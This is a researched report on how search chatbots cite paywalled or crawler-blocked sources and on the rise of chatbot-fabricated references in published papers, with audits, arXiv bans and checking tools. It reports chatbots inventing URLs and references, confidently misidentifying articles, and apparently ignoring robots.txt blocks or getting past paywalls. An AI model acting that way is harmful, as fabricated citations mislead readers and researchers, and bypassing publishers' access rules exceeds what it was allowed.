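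Researchers could test this by asking models from before and after a licensing deal for references on the same topics. They would need to compare the change for the licensed publisher with that for similar publishers without a deal, since newer models may recall all papers better. They would also need to know when the licensed articles entered the training data, which companies rarely disclose.

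## Search chatbots, paywalls and blocked crawlers

A model can correctly cite a paywalled paper from memory without having seen its full text. A search chatbot is supposed to base its answer on the source itself, but a paywall or a rule against crawlers can prevent it from reading that text.

A paywall stops people as well as programs, while a robots.txt file applies only to crawlers. The BBC, for example, lets people in Britain read its news website for free but tells AI companies' crawlers to keep out.

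Readers rarely notice a missing source, because the chatbot usually cites something else in its place, such as a copy on another website or a free article on the same subject.

### From question to citation

Most search chatbots go through five steps, and a source can drop out at any of them.

| Step | What happens | How a source can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model decides whether to search and writes the search terms | The model answers from memory instead |
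| Index | A search engine matches the terms against pages it has already collected | The publisher blocks the crawler that builds the index |
| Fetch | A program opens some of the results | The program meets a paywall or a block and gets only an abstract or the opening lines |
| Selection | The system ranks the results and passes the best passages to the model | An abstract offers fewer matching passages than the full text of a free article |
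| Writing | The model writes the answer and adds citations | The model uses a page without citing it, or cites a copy |

Chatbot products differ in whether they search the web for every question. *Research Paper (preprint): Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Price, 2025) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-Search always searched, while the ordinary GPT-4o with a search tool sometimes did not.

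Some chatbot answers cite no sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that 14.5% of ChatGPT's 380 answers had no citations, compared with 7.1% of those from Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% from Perplexity. When an answer has no citations, the chatbot may not have searched, or it may have searched and left out the sources.

Some chatbots also open more pages than they cite, and the search records that companies share with researchers may leave out some of those pages. A paywalled article may therefore have shaped an answer that doesn't cite it.

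### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test that covered all five steps at once. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, chose 20 news publishers, including some that allowed AI companies' crawlers, some that blocked them, some that had signed deals with AI companies and some that were suing them.

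The researchers picked ten articles at random from each publisher and copied an excerpt from each. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. This made 1,600 queries, 200 per tool. The researchers checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and URL.

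The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries.

| Tool | Some of the results |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Wrong on 37% of queries |
| ChatGPT | Misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined |
| DeepSeek | Credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts |
| Grok 3 | Wrong on 94% of queries; 154 of its citations led to error pages |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to a publisher's home page instead of the article |
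| Gemini | Completely correct only once; more than half of its answers had invented or broken URLs |
| Copilot | Declined more queries than it answered |

The eighth tool, Perplexity Pro, cost $20 a month, and Grok 3 cost $40. Both gave more right answers than their free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

Grok 3's rate of broken links is far higher than the rates in most tests of URLs, probably because the researchers asked for a URL every time. A tool that hadn't found the article had to decline, leave the URL out or make one up. Grok often made up the URL even when it had identified the right article.

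The tools also cited copies instead of originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but for three of the newspaper's ten articles, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions, which other websites republish with permission. The free version cited an unofficial copy of one article. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, yet ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of the newspaper's articles.

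A faithful copy is enough for a reader to check a quotation, but the publisher loses the visit and often the credit. The copy may also lack corrections that the publisher made later.

### Blocked articles found, permitted articles missed

The Tow Center expected the tools to identify articles from publishers that allowed their crawlers and to decline to answer when a publisher blocked them. It could check this for the five tools whose crawlers have publicly known names: ChatGPT, the two versions of Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Their results did not follow this pattern.

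Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawler and had no deal with the company.

Other tools failed on articles they were allowed to read. Ten of the 20 publishers permitted Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. None of the publishers blocked Copilot, which uses the same crawler as Microsoft's Bing, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no URL for it.

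The *National Geographic* result suggests, as the Tow Center says, that Perplexity may have ignored the magazine's robots.txt file. Neither the magazine nor Perplexity responded to the center's questions. But a correct answer doesn't prove that a tool opened the article, because other websites may have quoted the same passage. Searching Google for the excerpts also found the originals, so Google's index must have contained enough of the text to match them. A tool that uses another company's search engine could find an article the same way without sending its own crawler.

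The failures are easier to explain. A crawler that robots.txt allows to visit a page may never have done so. Even if the page is indexed, the tool may search for a few keywords from the excerpt instead of its exact wording, and miss an article that a person would find by pasting in the whole excerpt. Gemini also refused some questions because the excerpts seemed to be about politics.

We therefore can't predict from a publisher's robots.txt file whether a particular chatbot will cite that publisher correctly. The exact error rates are less informative because the researchers ran each query once, few people use chatbots to identify excerpts, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

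### What chatbots cite instead of a blocked source

A newer test shows how well chatbots can answer without the original article. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026 about stories from BBC services in six languages. Six chatbots answered the questions with web search switched on, usually within a day of the stories' publication.

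Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers and got 95.0% right. Suzgun and colleagues think the differences in citation partly reflect how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions, so Grok's higher citation rate may not mean its search is better.

These scores make the substitutes look somewhat better than they are, because each question came with five answer options. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

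The chatbots made 1,497 errors, which language models then sorted by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a chatbot that had read English-language shipping reports repeated their figure that Indians make up 10–12% of the world's merchant sailors, while a BBC Hindi article put the share at 7%.

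Such an answer counts as wrong because it differs from the BBC article, although the other source may be just as reliable. The citation would also pass most checks, since the page exists and supports the claim. Blocked crawlers are only part of the cause. Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

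A block can affect two products from the same company differently. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Perplexity used it in 36% of answers and Google's AI Overviews in 52.5%. Google lets publishers block Gemini without disappearing from its search results, which probably explains why AI Overviews often used the BBC and Gemini never cited it.

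ChatGPT's most common source was the *Guardian*, which appeared in 58% of its answers. The newspaper has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and IPPR considers such deals one reason for the uneven choice of sources. But the *Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, so its deal with OpenAI can't be the only reason it appears so often. The sample was small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions.

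Paywalls had little effect on whether chatbots could report Canadian news stories. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested four chatbots with web search on 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. A language model judged whether each answer included the article's distinctive content, such as its events, people and findings. The answers included this content for 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones.

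Bridgman and Owen explain that the chatbots can usually find a free version of a paywalled story because news agencies distribute the same stories to many outlets and competitors report the same events. They expect a paywall to protect only exclusive reporting. But in some cases the chatbots cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages word for word, which suggests that some retrieval tools can get past paywalls that stop human readers.

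The free version may not contain the same details as the original. Among the answers that covered an article's distinctive content, 51% differed from the article in some way. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because an accurate answer based on other reports would also count as different.

### Scholarly sources and the missing half

Research papers are harder to replace as sources than news articles. If two newspapers cover the same court ruling, a chatbot may be able to cite either one, but a clinical trial usually has one main report. If that report is paywalled and has no free copy, the chatbot has to rely on the abstract or cite a different work.

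Library Learning Space (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study comparing the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked 30 questions based on the skills that professional bodies expect in law, health sciences, and library and information science. The chatbots rarely retrieved paywalled sources, case law or systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question.

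The chatbots cited more scholarly sources for questions about health and were more likely to cite blogs and professional websites for questions about law. Perplexity and DeepSeek cited more sources than the others, and Copilot cited fewer.

Paywalls can't explain all of this, because many courts publish their decisions online for free and many systematic reviews are open access. The selection step may matter more in these cases. A law firm's blog post often answers a question in the plain words the user typed, whereas the answer in a judgment may be buried in fifty pages of legal reasoning. Chatbots may do better on health questions because PubMed Central has so many free articles. The study gives a rough picture, since it used only 30 questions across three fields, and some of them may not have needed case law or a systematic review.

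Developers of research tools sometimes describe the effect of paywalls themselves. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, present a deep research agent for scientists, which they call Deep Research (OpenAI's product of the same name is unrelated). Its literature search works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into separate queries for seven databases, including PubMed, Google Scholar and arXiv.
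2. The databases return several hundred candidate papers.
3. A program compares each abstract with the question and discards most of the papers.
4. A language model scores the rest and keeps 15 to 25.
5. In the fast mode, the system writes its answer from titles, abstracts and citation data. In the deep mode, it downloads the full papers where it can, splits them into passages and searches for the most relevant ones.

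A paywalled paper can pass the first four steps because its abstract is usually free, but it is dropped when the deep mode tries to download the full text. The detailed evidence in the answer then comes from the free papers, even if the paywalled one ranked higher.

Weidener and colleagues estimate that systems restricted to open-access work "may miss approximately half" of the relevant literature, depending on the field. They base this on the share of new papers that are free to read, which they put at 46% to 50% overall, but above 80% in astronomy and below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering.

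The researchers did not measure the loss directly. They tested only the system's data analysis, not its literature search. The system may also find some of the paywalled papers in that half and use their abstracts, so it would not miss them entirely. But an abstract usually leaves out most of the methods and many of the results, including details that could change a reader's view of the study.

Weidener and colleagues also cite Lau and Golder's comparison, in which AI search found 39.5% of the relevant studies and traditional searches found 94.5%. They attribute the gap to the AI search's restriction to open-access papers. But an AI tool can also miss studies because it searches fewer databases or keeps only the top-ranked results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from paywalls.

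They worry most about leading journals that rely on subscriptions and charge authors €9,500 or more to make an article free to read. GPT-4o cited several prestigious journals heavily when it wrote references from memory. A system that needs free full text could have the opposite bias and leave out famous papers that a model without search would name.

### AI-generated pages among the sources

If a chatbot can't use one page, it may turn to a page that another AI system wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measures how often chatbots cite such pages. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the 26,266 different pages that the chatbots cited. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text.

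Pangram classified 3,056 of the pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. But Allaham and Diakopoulos could not extract text from more than a quarter of the pages, some of which were PDFs, a common format for research papers and official reports. If AI wrote none of those pages, the flagged share would fall to about 12% of all cited pages.

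An AI-generated page may be accurate, and the audit did not check whether the flagged pages were. But such a page may also contain fabricated references or unsupported claims, and a chatbot that cites it makes those claims look better supported. The reader may also count the page as independent evidence, even if similar models wrote the page and the answer.

Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that the problem may arise partly because reputable news sites tend to block AI crawlers. Their audit doesn't test this. Testing it would require knowing which better sources the chatbots had tried and failed to open. AI-generated pages may also rank well simply because their owners designed them to match common searches.

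Most of the pages flagged as AI-generated came from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for 2.9% of the flagged pages. A third of the citations to those 25 domains went to government websites, and 15.2% went to Wikipedia. A reader with little time could therefore start by checking the websites they don't recognise.

### When a free source is the better citation

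Most readers can open a free source and check whether it supports the claim. If a chatbot cites a paywalled article, a reader without a subscription can confirm that the article exists and read the abstract, but often can't check whether the article supports the sentence that cites it. The chatbot may also have read only the abstract.

Many free sources are also peer-reviewed. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, academic publishers and research websites, including Nature and ScienceDirect, received 14.6% of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains.

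How much the missing sources matter depends on the question. Someone looking up the usual treatment for a common illness may need only one current guideline, which can be a free one. A researcher combining every trial of a drug needs the paywalled trials too, because the free ones alone may give a different average result. A lawyer needs the judgment itself, since a blog post about it has no legal authority.

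### Chatbots with access to licensed journals

Since late 2025, publishers and library suppliers have begun to connect paywalled collections to chatbots. Most of these products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a chatbot send requests to an outside service. EBSCO's *Connect Trusted Research Content to AI Systems* describes how one product, EBSCOhost AI Exchange, works. The chatbot sends the request to EBSCO, whose system checks the access rights, searches the licensed content and returns the material with its citation details. The chatbot then writes its answer from that material.

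This means the chatbot no longer has to fetch pages from a publisher's website as an anonymous visitor, because the service can confirm that the user or the user's library has paid.

Several companies offer versions of this:

- **Wiley AI Gateway.** According to UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery* (2025), this service connects material from Wiley and other publishers to Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat.
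- **GetFTR.** UKSG's *GetFTR Enables AI Tools to check access rights for academic content* (2026) describes a service that checks whether a reader has access to an article and supplies a link to the full text.
- **Discovery Bridge.** Silverchair, which runs websites for publishers, connects journals to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for people who already have access. Silverchair also says that the service automatically excludes retracted articles.
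- **Nexus Connect.** Research Information's *Clarivate launches Nexus Connect to bring library resources into AI chat environments* reports that students will be able to search their university library and open licensed articles from within ChatGPT or Claude. Five universities signed up as early adopters, and Clarivate scheduled wider early access for July 2026.

These descriptions come mainly from the companies that sell the products, and they cover what the products can do without measuring whether the answers improve. A connection to licensed text doesn't guarantee good citations. ChatGPT failed to identify nine of the ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper had a deal with OpenAI at the time. The model still has to use the connection, search with suitable terms and report the article accurately.

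A connection can also give access to less than a user expects. Tay's *MCP servers and academic search* examines Claude's connections to Wiley and PubMed. The PubMed connection can search for articles, return their bibliographic details and retrieve about 8 million full texts. Those texts come from PubMed Central and were already free to read, so a student whose university pays for thousands of journals gets no extra full text from this connection.

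Licensed access could also introduce a new bias. If a chatbot can read the full text of one publisher's journals but only the abstracts of another's, it may cite the first publisher more, even when the other has better evidence. Two people at different universities could then ask the same question and get different sources because their libraries subscribe to different journals.

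## Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers sometimes copy references from a chatbot into a paper without checking that the works exist. Two large audits found very different numbers of these fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that four archives would take in 146,932 in 2025. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 in about three years of biomedical papers. Both found a steep rise in fabricated references.

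### Estimating fabrication from missing titles

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each title, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found.

A missing title doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. The work may have appeared in an obscure journal, or software may have misread the reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared each month with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

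estimated fabrication rate = share of titles missing that month − share missing in November 2022

If 0.30% of titles were missing in November 2022 and 0.69% in August 2025, the estimated fabrication rate would be the difference, 0.39%, although the method doesn't show which of the missing titles are invented. The full calculation also adjusts for changes in the journals and conferences that papers cite.

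| Archive | Contents | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the monthly total, but Zhao and colleagues checked only a 10% sample of its papers. They seem to have multiplied the result by ten, because 0.27% of one month's references in the sample would be only about 800. The annual total also includes a forecast, because the data end in August. Zhao, Wang and colleagues projected the remaining months from an exponential growth curve (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*).

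To test the estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 missing titles from each of the four archives. In every archive, the share that turned out not to exist agreed with the estimate within the margin of error, which was wide because the samples were small.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few missing titles. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their titles missing rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half missing rose by only 0.1 points. The Lancet audit found a similar pattern. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. Those 246 papers, 9% of those affected, must contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references.

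### Why the Lancet audit found so many fewer

The Lancet audit looked for individual fabricated references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. It had four steps:

1. Keep only references that carry a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each article. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.
2. Compare each reference with the record for its identifier, and flag those that differ.
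3. Remove formatting problems with a program and then with a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.
4. Search for the remaining titles in four databases, and count a reference as fabricated only if none of them has it.

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, so we can compare their rates. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 references checked per paper, that is 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 0.27%, about 20 times higher.

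The first step probably explains most of the gap. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it had another paper's identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software often adds these identifiers by matching a reference to the wrong article. Topaz and colleagues describe the 23% of references they excluded as mostly websites, books and reports, but that 23% should also include most of the fabricated references. If both audits were right, about 95% of the fabricated references in PubMed Central would have no PubMed identifier.

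The audits also make different kinds of error. Three reviewers checked 500 entries from the Lancet audit and found its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may not be fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the audit missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

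Zhao and colleagues' method can overcount or undercount fabricated references. It counts anything that made titles harder to find after 2022 as fabrication, including delays in indexing new papers. It also counts references to real papers if their titles are badly corrupted. It misses references that combine a real title with invented authors, because it doesn't check authors.

Such counts can be badly wrong, as a smaller audit shows. In January 2026, a study of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17.0% of their references could not be traced. Its author withdrew that result in November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, explains that the program had read the references from PDF files, often joined identifiers to the text after them, and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. İlter repeated the audit with the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated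 references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

Zhao and colleagues' results are partly protected against this error because about 70% of their arXiv references came from source files. Misread references would also raise the baseline, so their effect would largely cancel out.

İlter's results also suggest that title-based checks miss many fabrications. Nine of the 13 references combined details of real papers with invented authors and an altered title or venue. One cited the real paper Self-Refine with the right identifier but invented authors, and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Zhao and colleagues accept a match if the longer title begins with the shorter one, so this reference would probably pass.

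### Chatbots, paper mills and the rise from mid-2024

Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither large audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. The evidence that chatbots drove the rise is indirect but fairly strong. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts look AI-written have more missing titles, and so do fields with more AI-written abstracts (correlation 0.44).

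Papers with fabricated references also tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots help inexperienced authors write more papers, and that these authors find it harder to spot an invented title because they know the literature less well.

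Real researchers named in fabricated references tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers in comparable real references. This resembles GPT-4o's tendency to cite famous papers, and it gives well-known researchers credit for work that doesn't exist.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may account for some of the rise in fabricated references in journals. CIDRAP describes one case from the Lancet audit in which the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so the two explanations overlap. Mills probably explain less of the rise on arXiv, because their customers usually want journal publications.

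ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publication times, saying that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with chatbots would appear from mid-2024. But 200 days is much shorter than the 18-month delay, and a paper submitted in March 2023 would come out by about September 2023. Publication times also can't explain why the rise on arXiv steepened at around the same time, because arXiv usually releases papers within days.

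Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects the spread of AI search and research assistants that generate citations from live web pages. Chatbots generally fabricate fewer references when they search, however. Search tools could still raise the total if they led many more authors to let AI choose their references. But Google and OpenAI released their deep research agents only in December 2024 and February 2025, so those products can't have started the rise.

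Another possibility is that authors first used ordinary chatbots to polish their prose and only later trusted them to find references. This would explain why signs of AI writing spread in early 2023, well before most of the fabricated references appeared. Researchers can't decide between these explanations without knowing which tools the authors used, and neither audit includes that information.

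### How an invented title begins to look real

A fabricated reference can become harder to detect once it is in print. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, and marks them "[citation]" when it has not found the work itself. Suppose a chatbot invents a title and one paper cites it. Someone writing a second paper searches for the title, finds the Google Scholar entry and takes it as confirmation. Someone writing a third paper copies the reference from the second, so the invented title now has three citations.

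Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if its "[citation]" entry in Google Scholar has at least three citations, or if the exact title appears in at least three records there. Many real books and foreign-language articles appear in Google Scholar only because other works cite them, so there is good reason to accept such entries. Requiring three mentions also keeps an invented title from passing when only one paper cites it. But an invented title that has spread widely enough to meet either threshold will be counted as real.

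So far this has probably had little effect on the estimates. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the threshold from three citations to two, the rise looked much the same. If many invented titles had already reached two citations, the lower threshold should have removed them and made the rise less steep.

There are early signs that papers are copying fabricated references from one another. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them has grown steeply since 2024, although some of these works may be real. Topaz also described a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and said that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated ones, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Copying is a more likely explanation for such repeats than independent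 invention, because models rarely invent the same title twice.

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's fabricated references, because developers train models on the open-access papers that contain them. They did not test this, and other evidence gives it little support so far. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 began to recall a paper's details when the paper had around 90 citations, and most invented titles probably have far fewer. Topaz also tested 26 models and found that they did not tend to reproduce fabricated references from published papers, although some of those papers may have been too recent to be in the models' training data.

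A direct test would mix invented titles cited in papers published before a model's training cutoff with similar invented titles that nobody had published. If the model rated the cited ones as more likely to be real, it would probably have learned them.

A search chatbot can retrieve a paper with a fabricated reference and copy that reference into its answer, even if it never learned the title in training. This requires only one published copy of the reference, so it may matter sooner than training does.

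### What gets past moderators and reviewers

Preprint servers and journals both have a chance to stop fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, the rejected papers had an estimated fabrication rate of 2.2%, about 4.5 times that of accepted papers. But an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv were in papers it accepted, because it accepts far more papers than it rejects.

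arXiv did not ask moderators to check references systematically, so this is not a test of how well they do it. Moderators often judge a paper by its title and abstract, and automated tools flag some papers for features such as an unusual bibliography.

Peer review removed few of the remaining fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that cited titles they couldn't find with the published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still in the published versions. The sample excludes preprints that no journal had published, so they couldn't measure how often reviewers rejected papers with fabricated references outright.

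The fabrication rate was markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the most highly cited papers and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

Computing conferences, which review papers much as journals do, have the same problem:

- **Machine learning and security.** Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated or had a largely wrong author list. Some award-winning papers had such references too.
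- **Language processing.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences of 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.
- **Computing education.** *Testing Our Foundations* reports that verified cases at the SIGCSE conference rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

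Official reports have also contained fabricated references, including at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, according to Retraction Watch.

### Should journals retract the papers?

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were only months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem.

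Editors and researchers disagree about the right response. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make others check their references.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference matters to the results. Topaz agrees. He favours retraction when fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and a published correction when one or two are incidental.

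One argument for retracting every paper that contains a fabricated reference is that its authors did not read the work they cited, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the paper. But their data may still be correct, and retracting a sound clinical trial over one sentence in its introduction would remove useful evidence.

Publishers have mostly kept some discretion over how they handle fabricated references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to the authors, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the references or the integrity of the whole manuscript. PLOS said it was exploring automatic screening of references. It doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and the author's institution decides whether it occurred.

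### Bans at arXiv and rejections at conferences

arXiv set a harsher penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. According to FlowingData (2026), which reproduces the announcement, fabricated references count as such evidence. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will.

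In practice, the second part seems more flexible. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the requirement applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, except people listed without their consent. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and reader complaints.

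Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) says that fewer than 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. It also reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references, but does not say how many.

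On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools. That month, Dietterich said arXiv was testing language models for screening submissions but was still far from using them for this.

Several AI conferences now reject papers over fabricated references, but their rules differ:

- **ICLR 2026.** ICLR treats fabricated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects affected papers without review.
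- **ACL 2026.** The conference checked the final versions of papers it had already accepted. A program flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed which works did not exist. ACL (2026) then rejected more than 100 papers, whose authors must go through the normal submission process again.
- **EMNLP 2026.** GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, announced that it would check every reference in every submission. Organisers review the flagged ones. A single reference that they can't verify may lead to rejection, and may bar all the authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.
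- **NeurIPS.** GPTZero says that the conference's policy allows it to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance over fabricated references. But after an outside analysis found such references in at least 53 accepted papers from 2025, the board's statement stressed that the use of language models was "rapidly evolving". Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reads the statement as a sign that the board was unsure what to do.

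### Automatic checks and false alarms

Rules this strict require reliable checks, because an author could lose a publication over a false alarm. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 that were fabricated or had other problems, such as wrong authors or DOIs.

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
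|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The false alarms matter even more in ordinary papers, where fabricated references are rare. On arXiv, an estimated 39 in every 10,000 references are fabricated. If RefChecker performed the same way on 10,000 of these references, it would catch about 38 of the fabricated ones but also flag about 5,000 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

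RefChecker can perform much better than this in practice. When Russinovich and colleagues, who built it, used it on conference papers, the rate of likely fabrications was usually below 1%, so it can't have wrongly flagged close to half of the references. They followed up doubtful cases with a web search and ignored small errors such as a wrong year. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper, so price is not a serious obstacle, but somebody still has to confirm the flagged references by hand, as ACL's organisers did.

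There is little evidence yet on whether the penalties discourage authors. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit's in February 2026, both before arXiv announced its ban. ACL's experience suggests that the threat of rejection is not enough by itself. Its organisers had already rejected submissions with fabricated references during peer review, yet still found such references in more than 100 accepted papers. The final check kept those papers out of the proceedings.

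Papers that arXiv rejects may also reappear elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told reporters that they will become another platform's problem. Repeating the analysis by Zhao and colleagues for late 2026 could test this by showing whether the fabrication rate fell on arXiv and rose at the same time on servers with weaker rules.
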